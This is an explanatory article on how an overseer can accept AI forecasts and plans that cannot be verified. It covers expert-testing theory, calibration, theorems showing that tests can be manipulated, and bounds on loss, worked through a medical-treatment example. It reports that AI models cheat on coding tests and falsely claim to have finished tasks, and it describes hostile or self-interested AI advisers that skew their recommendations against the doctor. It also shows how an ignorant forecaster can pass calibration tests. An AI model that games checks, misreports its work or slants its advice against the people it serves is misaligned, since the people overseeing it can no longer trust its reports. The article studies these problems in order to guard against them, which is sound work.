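# Accepting AI predictions and plans that cannot be verified, with a bound on the harm

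## What does it mean to accept a model without knowing that it is true?

Suppose a person or institution, the overseer, has to act, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system offers a prediction of how events will unfold or a plan that rests on such a prediction. The overseer cannot find out beforehand whether the prediction is true. The AI may know a great deal or nothing at all, and it may have aims that the overseer does not share. Researchers study what rule an overseer should use to accept or refuse such advice, and how much the overseer could lose by following that rule.

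Most of the theory is older than the AI systems to which people now apply it. Since the 1990s, economists have studied how to test a human expert who may be a fraud. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) describes this field as "strategic hypothesis testing". The field began with the discovery that a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the data can often pass. A second line of work aims to limit the damage a fraud can do, rather than to expose the fraud.

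Overseers have more reason to want AI forecasts than they did a year ago. In the summer of 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a margin too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2025, the margin was about 20 points. But a tournament rewards accuracy, and an AI whose forecasts decide what a hospital or government does may have something to gain from a forecast besides a good score.

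### Models, forecasts and the default

In each period, the overseer acts and then observes an outcome, which in the simplest case is 1 or 0. A *forecast* is a probability that the next outcome will be 1. A *model* is a rule that gives a forecast after every possible history of outcomes, including the many that never occur. Olszewski and Sandroni define a model this way in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), though they call it a "theory". They assume nothing about the process behind the outcomes, because an overseer who knew, for example, that the outcomes were independent draws with fixed odds could learn the odds from the data and would hardly need an expert.

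An *informed forecaster* knows the true model. An *uninformed forecaster* knows nothing about the data but may know a lot about how the overseer will judge the forecasts. Even the true model gives only the odds of the next outcome. Similarly, someone who has looked inside an urn can tell a gambler how many of the balls win but not which ball will be drawn.

The overseer's *prior* is the model the overseer held before the AI offered one. The *default* is what the overseer would do without the AI, often the best action under the prior. An overseer can have a default without a prior. In Olszewski and Peski's *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, the decision maker knows nothing about the odds but still has an action to fall back on. A *best response* to a forecast is the action with the highest expected payoff if the forecast is true. A *test* is a rule that gives a verdict of pass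 or fail based on forecasts and observed outcomes.

Accepting a model means taking best responses to its forecasts. This is a policy for acting, so an overseer can adopt it while doubting that the model is true, and can give it up later.

### A patient who may need treatment

Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) gives a simple example. A doctor decides whether to give a patient a risky treatment, such as cardiac ablation for an irregular heartbeat. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who does not, and 0 for not treating. If the probability of need is p, the expected payoff of treatment is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so treatment is worthwhile when p is at least one half (at exactly one half the doctor is indifferent and, by convention, treats). Suppose that, according to the records, 40% of such patients need treatment. Under that prior, treatment has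 an expected payoff of −0.2, so the default is not to treat, which has a payoff of 0.

Now the AI forecasts a probability of 0.8 for a particular patient. The best response is to treat, which has an expected payoff of 0.6 if the forecast is true. If the forecast is false, the expected payoff depends on the true probability.

| AI's forecast | True probability | Doctor's action | Expected payoff |
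|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | treat | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | treat | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | treat | −0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | do not treat | 0 |

A forecast of 0.8 when the true probability is 0.6 is false, but the doctor still gains from it because both numbers are above one half. If the forecast is 0.2 and the true probability is 0.9, the doctor misses a patient who almost certainly needs help. The doctor then acts as the default would and so loses nothing compared with it, although a truthful forecast would have been worth 0.8.

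Suppose the doctor treats the patient because of the 0.8 forecast, and the patient turns out not to have needed it, for a payoff of −1. This one case can't show whether the forecast was wrong, because a forecast of 0.8 allows for one such outcome in five. Foster and Vohra raise the same question in *Calibration* (2011) about a 25% chance of rain followed by rain, which one day's weather can't settle either.

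A longer record gives better evidence about a model, but only up to a point. The usual measure is the *likelihood*, the probability that the model gave to the outcomes that occurred. It is the product, across periods, of the forecast where the outcome was 1 and one minus the forecast where the outcome was 0. If the AI forecasts 0.8 for each of ten patients and eight of them need treatment, its model has a likelihood of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², about 0.0067. The prior, which gives 0.4 for each patient, has a likelihood of 0.4⁸ × 0.6², about 0.00024. The likelihood of the AI's model is therefore about 28 times that of the prior. But a model that gave probability 1 to the eight and 0 to the other two would have had a likelihood of 1, and the doctor cannot rule out that the AI had such a model and withheld it. A good record on ten patients also does not constrain what the same model predicts for the eleventh.

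### Why a forecast is not like a proof

Some AI outputs can be verified, so the overseer does not have to accept them without knowing that they are true. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, so it could be verified even though it was too long for anyone to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that by the next day volunteers had established that the statement in Lean's standard library really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. None of these checks depends on who or what wrote the proof,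 or why.

Mathematicians used to rely on authors they knew and journals they trusted. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that they can build on a formalized result wherever it comes from. They still have to trust the checker. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every proof, and during 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recounts that Lean's developers responded by supporting the development of 36 competing checkers and beginning to build checkers with their own correctness proofs.

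Nothing similar exists for the statement that this patient needs treatment with probability 0.8. Lean could verify that treating is the best response to a probability of 0.8, but it could not verify the probability itself. That would require facts about the patient that the text of an argument can't supply and that emerge only after the doctor has acted.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a spectrum of tasks. Proofs are at the "crisp" end, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer. "Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" are at the other end, where there are no clear criteria and human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper's main example is assessing whether the next AI system is safe to deploy, which is in effect a forecast used to make a decision. In most fields later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but an overoptimistic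 safety assessment can lead to deployment before anyone has caught the error.

Plans bring a further difficulty. In the treatment example, we can suppose that the doctor eventually learns whether the patient needed treatment, even if the patient wasn't treated. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a harder setting, in which an observer sees only the result of the action taken. In that setting, if the overseer declines a plan, nobody finds out how it would have gone.

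### What the overseer might want

An overseer might want to know whether the AI is an informed forecaster. The overseer might also care about their own payoff, and want to profit when the model is true or avoid losing when it is false. It is natural to suppose that the overseer has to find out whether the AI is informed before using its model for either purpose.

Olszewski and Peski argue that the connection is looser than that. A decision maker has to take some default action even without an expert. She gains nothing from a forecast that recommends that same action, and she should welcome one that improves her decision, whoever supplied it. So instead of requiring a good test to pass informed experts and fail uninformed ones, they require that the decision maker earn nearly as much with an informed expert as she would if he honestly told her all he knew, and hardly less than the default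 payoff with an uninformed one. They call an arrangement *epsilon-safe* if her payoff never falls more than a small amount, epsilon, below the default payoff, for any sequence of outcomes and any forecasts. They show that a decision maker who cares only about long-run averages can meet both requirements without having to learn which kind of expert she hired.

The doctor's case shows how much the aims can differ. A doctor who ignores the AI is safe but gains nothing. One who always follows it gains the full value of a true model, which is 0.4 per patient if the AI can pick out exactly the 40% who need treatment. If the model is false, the same doctor can lose as much as 0.6 per patient, by treating exactly the 60% who do not need it. Neither policy helps the doctor tell whether the AI is informed. *You won't harm me if you fool me*, by Echenique and Shmaya, builds the protective aim into a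 test that passes a true model, and passes a false one only where adopting it would do no substantial harm.

### Who might be giving the advice

Most of the expert-testing literature is about forecasters who know nothing about the data and choose their forecasts to pass the test. An AI can end up behaving like such a forecaster without planning to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default when given impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples.

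A different worry is an AI that knows the truth but has its own aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates the accuracy of an AI's beliefs from the fit between its values and the overseer's, and treats the overseer as unsure of both. On this analysis, handing an AI every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment of values, but handing it one kind of decision can make sense with much less if it is accurate enough. People similarly hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advice is worth more than the fee. A medical AI that gains from each treatment would nudge a patient whose true probability is 0.45 over the treatment threshold, at an expected loss of 0.1 to the doctor. It would still be right about a patient at 0.9, so the doctor might reasonably keep using it.

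Nobody would keep using an AI that knows the truth and aims to do harm, if they could recognise it. Fudenberg and Liang model a misaligned AI that knows how patients' attributes relate to their need for treatment. It reports whatever will hurt the doctor most, limited only by the need to agree with what the doctor already knows. Instead of targeting borderline patients, it recommends treatment for people who certainly do not need it, and the doctor loses 1 for each person treated unnecessarily.

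A theorem about one of these advisers may not apply to the others. Olszewski and Peski's contracts pay the expert a small bonus in proportion to the decision maker's gains, which gives a self-interested expert a reason to be honest. A hostile AI that is indifferent to the bonus has no such reason, so the guarantee of near-ideal profit no longer applies. The safety guarantee still applies because it holds for every forecast, including malicious ones.

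### What a bound on the loss has to state

No one can prove or refute the claim that the overseer cannot lose much until we specify a default, a measure of loss, and a range of probabilities or outcomes over which the claim holds.

The default matters because a promise to do no worse than a harmful default gives little protection. If the hospital had been treating everyone, at −0.2 per patient, an AI could lose 0.2 per patient forever and still match the default.

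Whether the harm from an AI counts as acceptable can depend on whether loss is measured as a total or an average. Suppose an AI causes the mistreatment of its first hundred patients and no others. The total loss is 100, but the average loss is 0.01 over ten thousand patients and zero in the limit of an endless sequence. Olszewski and Peski rely on this property of averages. Their contracts grant the expert a grace period during which the decision maker cannot dismiss him, and harm to patients in that period does not affect the long-run average.

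It is easy to overlook which cases a bound covers. Epsilon-safety covers every individual sequence of outcomes, but it compares payoffs with the outcomes held fixed, so it does not cover an AI whose forecasts change who falls ill. Echenique and Shmaya's guarantee is weaker because it concerns the expected payoff under the overseer's own prior. Suppose the doctor's prior gives every patient a 0.4 probability of being ill, and the doctor will tolerate an expected loss of 0.25 per treated patient. Under that prior, the expected loss from following a false recommendation to treat is 0.2, which is within the limit. But if a hostile AI knows which patients are healthy and recommends treating only them, the loss is 1 per treated patient. The 0.2 figure is correct only if the patients the AI selects are as likely to be ill as the rest.

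## How can a forecaster who knows nothing pass a calibration test?

An overseer who wants to know whether an AI is informed will probably start by checking its past forecasts. For example, the overseer could take the days on which the AI forecast a 30% chance of rain and see whether it rained on about 30% of them. A forecaster is *calibrated* if its forecasts match the observed frequencies in this way for every probability it uses.

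A calibration test exposes some bad forecasters. Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while pessimistic pundits gave a 70% chance to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight did much better. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) reproduces its record, in which 9% of the 107,962 outcomes given a 10% chance happened. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can also build a record in which forecasts match frequencies.

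### Measuring calibration

Suppose a forecaster has made T daily forecasts. For each value p that the forecaster used, let n(p) be the number of days with that forecast, and let f(p) be the fraction of those days on which it rained. The *calibration error* is the average gap between forecast and frequency, where each value counts in proportion to its use:

K = Σ (n(p)/T) × |f(p) − p|

The sum runs over all the values p. Here is the calculation for ten days on which the forecaster said 30% four times and 70% six times.

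| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency | Gap | Contribution to K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 |

The calibration error is 0.14, or 14 percentage points. Multiplying it by T gives the *total error*, here 1.4 days, which is the sum of the gaps between the number of rainy days and the number the forecasts implied (1 against 1.2, and 3 against 4.2). Some authors square the gaps, which makes little difference because one version of the error goes to zero exactly when the other does.

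It rained on four of the ten days, so someone who had said 40% every day would have had a calibration error of zero. Those forecasts would not have helped anyone tell which days would be wet. Foster and Vohra give an example of useful forecasts that are less well calibrated. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one has an error of 10 points. Those forecasts are still far more useful than a constant 50%, which is perfectly calibrated.

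But the 40% forecaster needed to know the frequency of rain in advance, and that frequency might have changed halfway through. It seems nobody could promise to be calibrated without knowing something about the weather.

### Why truthful forecasters pass

A test is of little use if it rejects people who know the truth. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a calibration test passes them in the long run. The forecaster in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* has a model of the weather and each day announces the model's probability of rain. A tester selects a set of days by any rule, such as "days when the forecast is close to 30%" or "days after rain", but must decide whether to include each day before seeing that day's weather. Dawid proved that if the set keeps growing, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days shrinks to zero, with probability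 1 according to the forecaster's model. If that model is true, the forecaster will therefore be calibrated with probability 1.

The proof treats each day as a fair bet. If the forecast is the true probability of rain given the past, the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast has an expected value of zero. After n such bets a gambler's winnings are typically of order √n, so the winnings per bet shrink towards zero. Pomatto points out in *Calibration and Approachability* that the test therefore has no risk of rejecting an expert who predicts according to the true law, and that the tester needs no theory of the weather.

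Dawid found the result troubling. It applies to any forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another, however wrong they are. Joseph Kadane's comment on the paper describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are consistent, so by the theorem this person must be certain of being calibrated. Dawid doubted that any model could be calibrated whatever the weather did.

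### Defeating a forecaster who does not randomise

Dawid's doubt was right for a forecaster who follows a fixed rule, so that the past determines today's forecast. Suppose an opponent, called nature in the literature, knows the rule and chooses the weather. Nature works out today's forecast and makes it rain exactly when that forecast is below 50%. The rain frequency is then 100% for every forecast below 50% and zero for every other forecast. The gap between forecast and frequency is at least 50 percentage points at every value, so the calibration error never falls below 0.5.

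A sensible rule is to say 50% on the first day and after that announce the frequency of rain so far. Suppose, though, that it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. The forecast for day 1 is 50%, so it stays dry. The forecast for day 2 is then 0%, so it rains. It has now rained on half the days, so the forecast for day 3 is 50% and it stays dry. The forecast for day 4 is 33%, and it rains. The weather alternates, and anyone who spotted the pattern could predict it perfectly, but this forecaster says 50% before every other day, and all of those days are dry when about half should be rainy.

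Oakes (1985) used a similar construction in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* to answer Dawid's question. In his construction, the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it, so no fixed rule is calibrated against all possible weather.

### The Foster and Vohra theorem

Nature's method depends on knowing today's forecast. If the forecaster chooses at random between 40% and 60%, nature may know the odds of each forecast but must choose the weather before seeing which one was drawn. Depending on the records so far, rain could worsen the record at 40% and improve the record at 60%, or the reverse.

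Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can pass by randomising. For any tolerance ε > 0, there is a randomised rule whose calibration error on every sequence of outcomes is eventually below ε with probability greater than 1 − ε. The probability refers only to the forecaster's own random draws, because the theorem assumes nothing about the weather. The result holds even if an adversary who knows the rule and all the earlier forecasts chooses the weather, as long as the adversary chooses each day's weather without seeing that day's draw.

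Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". The paper had circulated as a technical report since 1991.

### The minimax theorem

Hart found a short proof in 1995, during a lecture by Foster. It uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem covers games in which two players, Ann and Bob, each have a finite list of strategies and may choose among them at random. Suppose that whatever probabilities Bob announced for his choice, Ann could find a reply that earned her at least v on average. Then Ann has a single random strategy that earns at least v on average whatever Bob does, even if he announces nothing.

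In the game of matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match. If Bob announces that he will show heads 60% of the time, Ann shows heads and wins 60% of the time. Whatever odds he announces, she can win at least half the time. So she must have one strategy that wins half the time against any play of Bob's. That strategy is to toss her coin.

This kind of inference is invalid in ordinary logic. As Hart notes, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The inference is valid here only because the lists are finite and the players can randomise. If Ann couldn't randomise, she could still match any choice Bob announced, but neither heads nor tails would match both of his choices.

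### The proof

To use the theorem, Hart turns forecasting into a finite game. The game lasts T days, and the forecaster may use only N evenly spaced values, such as 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95% for N = 10. Every probability is therefore within 1/(2N) of a permitted forecast. The forecaster plays to minimize the calibration error against an opposing player, called nature, whose objective is to maximize it.

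Now suppose that nature has to announce its strategy before the first day, including the odds of any random choices. After each history, the forecaster can calculate the true probability of rain and round it to the nearest permitted value. Calibration error can still come from rounding, which contributes at most 1/(2N), and from chance, because the number of rainy days will differ somewhat from the number expected. On n days with the same forecast, this difference is on average at most ½√n. Added up over all N values, this bound is largest when the forecaster uses each value T/N times, which gives N × ½√(T/N) = ½√(NT) days. Dividing by T gives ½√(N/T), which is at most 1/(2N) if T is at least N³. The expected calibration error is then at most 1/(2N) + 1/(2N) = 1/N.

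So the forecaster has a good reply to any strategy of nature that it knows in advance. By the minimax theorem, it also has a single randomised strategy whose expected calibration error is at most 1/N against every strategy of nature, even if it knows nothing about the weather. With N = 10, a thousand days are enough for an expected error of at most 10 percentage points.

The bound is the same in the middle step, where the forecaster knows nature's strategy, and in the conclusion, where the forecaster knows nothing. The worst case for a forecaster who knows the odds is as bad as the worst case for one who knows nothing but randomises well. An overseer therefore can't use a calibration test to tell the two apart. If the overseer sets the permitted error high enough for informed forecasters to stay within it on average in every possible world, an uninformed forecaster can stay within it on average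 too.

The proof shows that the strategy exists but does not identify it, and searching for it would be hopeless. By Foster and Vohra's way of counting, a forecaster who chooses among eleven possible forecasts on each of ten days has 11¹⁰²³ strategies even without randomising, a number with more than a thousand digits.

### A rule simple enough to run by hand

Fortunately for the uninformed forecaster, there are explicit rules as well. Foster and Hart's is about as simple as one could hope for. The forecasts are 0, 1/N, 2/N, and so on up to 1. For each value the forecaster keeps track of the error so far, which is the frequency of rain after that forecast minus the forecast itself (or zero if the forecaster hasn't used it yet). Each day the forecaster does one of two things:

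- If some value has an error of zero, forecast that value.
- Otherwise, find two neighbouring values where the lower has a positive error (too much rain) and the upper a negative one (too little). Choose between them at random, with odds that favour the one with the smaller error. If the errors are +0.1 and −0.3, the odds are three to one for the value with +0.1.

Such a pair always exists when no error is zero. The error at 0% must be positive, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days, and the error at 100% must likewise be negative, so the sign changes somewhere in between.

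The table shows the rule applied over six days with N = 2, which allows forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100%. When several values have an error of zero, the forecaster takes the lowest. Errors are shown as of the start of each day.

| Day | Error at 0% | Error at 50% | Error at 100% | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | rain |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | dry |
| 3 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | 100% | dry |
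| 4 | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0% (odds 1/3) or 50% (odds 2/3); the draw is 50% | rain |
| 5 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% | rain |
| 6 | +1 | +0.17 | −1 | 50% (odds 6/7) or 100% (odds 1/7); the draw is 50% | dry |

After day 6 it has rained on two of the four days with a forecast of 50%, so the error for that forecast is zero again. The forecasts of 0% and 100% were completely wrong, but the forecaster made each of them only once, and those two days will hardly matter in a record of a thousand days.

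Day 4 shows why the rule works. To repair the record, today's error should have the opposite sign to the past error at the same forecast value, so the forecaster wants the product of the two to be zero or negative. The weather, a, is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. With probability 1/3 the forecast is 0%, and the product is 1 × (a − 0). With probability 2/3 the forecast is 50%, and the product is −0.5 × (a − 0.5). The expected product is a/3 − a/3 + 1/6, which is 1/6 whether or not it rains. This remainder comes from the gap of 0.5 between the two forecasts, and it shrinks as the grid gets finer. Foster and Hart prove that the expected calibration error is at most 1/(2N) in the long run. With N = 10 that is 5 percentage points, and no rule restricted to those eleven forecasts can guarantee less, because it might rain independently each day with a probability of 5%, halfway between two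 permitted values.

Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting" rather than forecasting, since the forecaster only looks at past errors and makes no real prediction. They argue that calibration is so easy to achieve that finding it should not surprise anyone. They don't claim that sites like FiveThirtyEight consciously work this way, and they note that forecasters also face tests of accuracy. Calibration still has some value to a user, who can apply a simple rule such as "take an umbrella above 70%".

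The guarantee holds only if the weather does not react to the announced forecast. If an AI announces a high probability that a bank will fail, and depositors withdraw their money as a result, the forecast has affected the outcome. In such cases, drawing the forecast at random gives no more protection than a fixed rule if everyone sees the drawn forecast before the outcome.

### How fast the error can shrink

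An overseer has limited time, so it matters how quickly an uninformed forecaster can become calibrated. In Hart's proof, a finer grid reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer days at each value, so luck matters more. The best compromise there is to let N grow like the cube root of T, which makes the total error grow no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average error per forecast then falls like 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many forecasts.

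For 10,000 forecasts, or about 27 years of daily weather, Hart's result allows N = 21, because 21³ is 9,261. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/21, just under 5 percentage points.

An overseer can demand a smaller error to expose such a forecaster, but only up to a point, because even a truthful forecaster will have some error by luck. Suppose a truthful forecaster rounds to whole percentages, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Each percentage is then forecast about 100 times in 10,000 days, and chance alone produces a calibration error of about 3 points. Coarser rounding would reduce this error, but a strict limit will still fail some forecasters who know the true probabilities.

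Researchers have spent decades trying to find the best possible rate. The T^(2/3) upper bound comes from Foster and Vohra's theorem. For a long time the only lower bound was √T, which comes from fair coin tosses. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 40, and no forecaster can predict in which direction. In 2021 Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, raised it again to T^0.54389 and made the first improvement on the upper bound, lowering it to T^(2/3 − c) for some positive c that they did not calculate. Their lower bound uses a single random process fixed in advance, and it applies to every forecaster, including one who knows that process exactly.

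These results come from a board game that Qiao and Valiant invented and Dagan and colleagues modified. The board is a row of cells, each representing a narrow range of probabilities. The first player points to an empty cell. The second may remove minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to its right, then puts a plus or minus sign in it. The first player wants many signs left at the end, and the second wants few. A plus sign means it has rained too often after forecasts in that range.

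A forecaster who knows the odds can sometimes improve a calibration record by misreporting them. Suppose it has rained on too many of the 70% days, and the forecaster knows that today's chance of rain is 60%. Announcing 70% anyway adds a day with a lower chance of rain to the 70% record, which reduces the expected excess. This corresponds to removing a plus sign to the right. The signs that remain at the end are errors the forecaster could not cancel. Dagan and colleagues found a way of placing signs that always leaves few enough to improve on the old bound.

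Their proof also relied on the minimax theorem, so it did not provide a practical method. Zhang's *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* supplied one in July 2026. Zhang's forecaster uses its own estimates of the chance of rain in place of the true chances, and a second procedure corrects errors in those estimates. The running time grows roughly like T^(7/2), or something like 10¹⁵ steps for 10,000 forecasts. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* gave the first explicit exponent below two thirds, 0.662942288.

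The table converts these rates into an average error for 10,000 forecasts. It ignores the constant factors in the bounds, so the figures are useful only for comparing the rates.

| Bound | Total error | Average error for T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, coin tosses | T^0.5 | 1.0 points |
| Lower, Qiao and Valiant | T^0.528 | 1.3 points |
| Lower, Dagan and colleagues | T^0.54389 | 1.5 points |
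| Upper, Dai and Fishelson | T^0.66294 | 4.5 points |
| Upper, Foster and Vohra | T^0.66667 | 4.6 points |

The recent progress on the upper bound is important to mathematicians but would make almost no difference to an overseer, because an uninformed forecaster could already do nearly as well with the older methods. All of these bounds also assume the worst possible weather for the forecaster. An uninformed forecaster may do considerably better on real weather, which isn't chosen to make forecasts fail.

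### Smooth calibration

The usual measure of calibration error treats 50% and 50.001% as unrelated forecasts. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, describe a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day when it rains on half the days, and so has no calibration error. If the forecaster adds a different tiny amount each day, no two forecasts are the same, so each is compared only with its own day's outcome, which is about 50 points away. Over T days, the total error jumps from zero to about T/2.

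*Smooth calibration error* avoids this by pooling nearby forecasts. Let pₜ be the forecast on day t and xₜ the outcome. The error is the largest value of Σ w(pₜ)(xₜ − pₜ) a tester can get by choosing a weight function w. The weights must lie between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts do, so similar forecasts get similar weights.

With this measure, a forecaster no longer needs to randomise. Suppose again that it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half. If a forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50.1%, it rains after every 49.9% forecast and never after a 50.1% forecast. The ordinary calibration error is about 50 percentage points, but when the two forecasts are pooled, it rained on half the days with a forecast of about 50%. Ji and Gu cite an explicit rule, due to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, that makes no random choices. For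 any sequence of T outcomes, changing the rule's forecasts by a total of at most 2√T + 1 would make them perfectly calibrated. For 10,000 forecasts, that is at most 201, or an average of about 2 percentage points per forecast.

It was not obvious that √T was the best possible rate. Someone who truthfully says 50% before each toss of a fair coin has a smooth calibration error of order √T, since nothing offsets a surplus of heads or tails. But Qiao and Zheng showed in 2024 that a forecaster can do much better than the truthful one on the same tosses by adjusting each forecast slightly to make up for earlier errors. The error then grows only like a power of log T.

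In November 2026 Ji and Gu, who developed part of the proof with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, found a strategy for nature that penalises such shading. When there has been more rain than the forecasts implied, nature makes further rain more likely, so a forecaster who tries to catch up has to move away from 50%, and the tester can detect the resulting errors. If the surplus still reaches √T/3, nature makes it rain every day from then on, and the surplus can never shrink. Against this strategy, every forecaster, randomised or not, has an expected smooth calibration error of at least (9/155)√T. The best possible rate for smooth calibration is therefore √T, which an uninformed forecaster can achieve.

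## Is there any test that only an informed forecaster passes?

Economists have proved that nearly every test an overseer could carry out has the same weakness as calibration. If the test reliably passes forecasters who report the true model, whatever that model is, then a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it too. This applies whether the test looks at runs of wet days, at summer and winter separately, or at some statistic that nobody has thought of yet.

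### The impossibility theorems

Suppose an AI has to submit a complete model of the weather before the first day. After a fixed number of days, the overseer applies a test to decide whether the model passes given the weather so far. The test can be any rule, as long as the true model passes with a probability of at least 95%, whichever model is true. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that an uninformed forecaster can then draw a model at random, from a suitable distribution, and pass with a probability as close to 95% as the forecaster likes, whatever the weather turns out to be. The literature calls such a test *manipulable*.

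The proof follows the pattern of Hart's proof for calibration, except that nature picks the true model and the forecaster picks a model to announce. If nature had to reveal its model first, the forecaster would announce the same one and pass at least 95% of the time. Choosing between models at random doesn't help nature, because the random choice is equivalent to another model, and the test must also pass a forecaster who announces that one. The minimax theorem therefore gives the forecaster a single random strategy that does almost as well when nature reveals nothing. Nature's options include models that make one particular sequence of outcomes certain, so the strategy works for every sequence. Because both players have infinitely many options, the proof needs a more general version of the theorem, which requires the probability of passing to change smoothly with the true model, and the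 deadline guarantees this.

The theorem does not identify the strategy, but *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example in which it is easy to find. The overseer has a benchmark model, such as one that treats each day's weather as a fair coin toss. A forecaster passes if its model gave the weather of the first ten days a higher probability than the benchmark did. The benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. An uninformed forecaster can pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible, and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. It fails only if the weather follows the sequence it ruled out, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024 whatever process produces the weather.

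An earlier theorem (Sandroni, 2003) covers tests with a deadline that use only the forecasts made along the observed history. Other theorems remove the deadline but restrict what the test can use. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni) covers tests whose decision to reject a model on a given day does not depend on its forecasts for later days. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) covers tests in which the overseer sees one forecast a day and may wait for the whole infinite record before giving a verdict. Such a test must be *Borel*, which roughly means that the overseer could build it up from questions about finitely many days in a countable number of steps. The axiom of choice implies that some non-Borel tests are impossible for an ignorant expert to manipulate, but nobody could carry one out.

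| Theorem | What the test may use | When it must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sandroni (2003) | forecasts along the observed history | by a deadline |
| Olszewski and Sandroni, future-independent tests | forecasts up to the day of rejection | no deadline |
| Shmaya | forecasts along the observed history | no deadline |
| Olszewski and Sandroni, empirical tests | the whole model | by a deadline |

In each case, a test that passes the truth is manipulable.

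### Why passing the truth causes the trouble

It seems fair to require that a test pass the true model. If it must do so whatever the true model is, it must also pass models that amount to admitting ignorance.

Suppose the overseer knows that it will either rain every day or never rain. A forecaster who doesn't know which can only guess, so comparing its forecast with the weather will expose it half the time. Now suppose the test must also pass a model in which a fair coin toss on the first day decides between permanent rain and permanent drought. This model forecasts a 50% chance of rain on day 1, then predicts that every later day will be the same as day 1. If the model is true, each sequence has a probability of one half, so a test that passes it 95% of the time can't fail it on either sequence. An uninformed forecaster can therefore announce this model and pass whether it rains or not.

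Olszewski and Sandroni prove that the same problem arises for any set of models that is *convex* and compact. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and compactness is a technical condition that the set of all models satisfies.

An overseer may not need a test that passes every forecaster who honestly reports the true model, whichever model that is. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, considers changing such a test so that it always fails one particular model. An overseer with a prior over models would object only if that prior gave the model a positive probability of being exactly true, and there are too many possible models for any prior to do that for all of them. An overseer who insisted on passing every truth would need a set of priors that includes, for each model, one that gives that model positive probability, and would have to judge each test by the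 prior under which it does worst.

### Asking for the whole model in advance

If the overseer can wait indefinitely and use the whole model, none of these theorems applies. Dekel and Feinberg (2006) and Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, found tests of this kind that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass. No matter how an uninformed forecaster randomises, there are sequences of outcomes on which it will almost certainly fail.

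A human expert could hardly supply the whole model required. Even for 30 days of rain or no rain, it would contain more than a billion forecasts, one for each day and each possible history before it. An AI could meet this requirement more easily, because the overseer can keep a frozen copy of the system and later ask it for a forecast after any imagined history.

The time a test takes is a more serious obstacle. Even under a nonmanipulable test, an uninformed forecaster can avoid rejection with high probability for any number of days it chooses, however large. It has to choose the number in advance, and no strategy works forever, but these limits don't help an overseer who has to act within a year.

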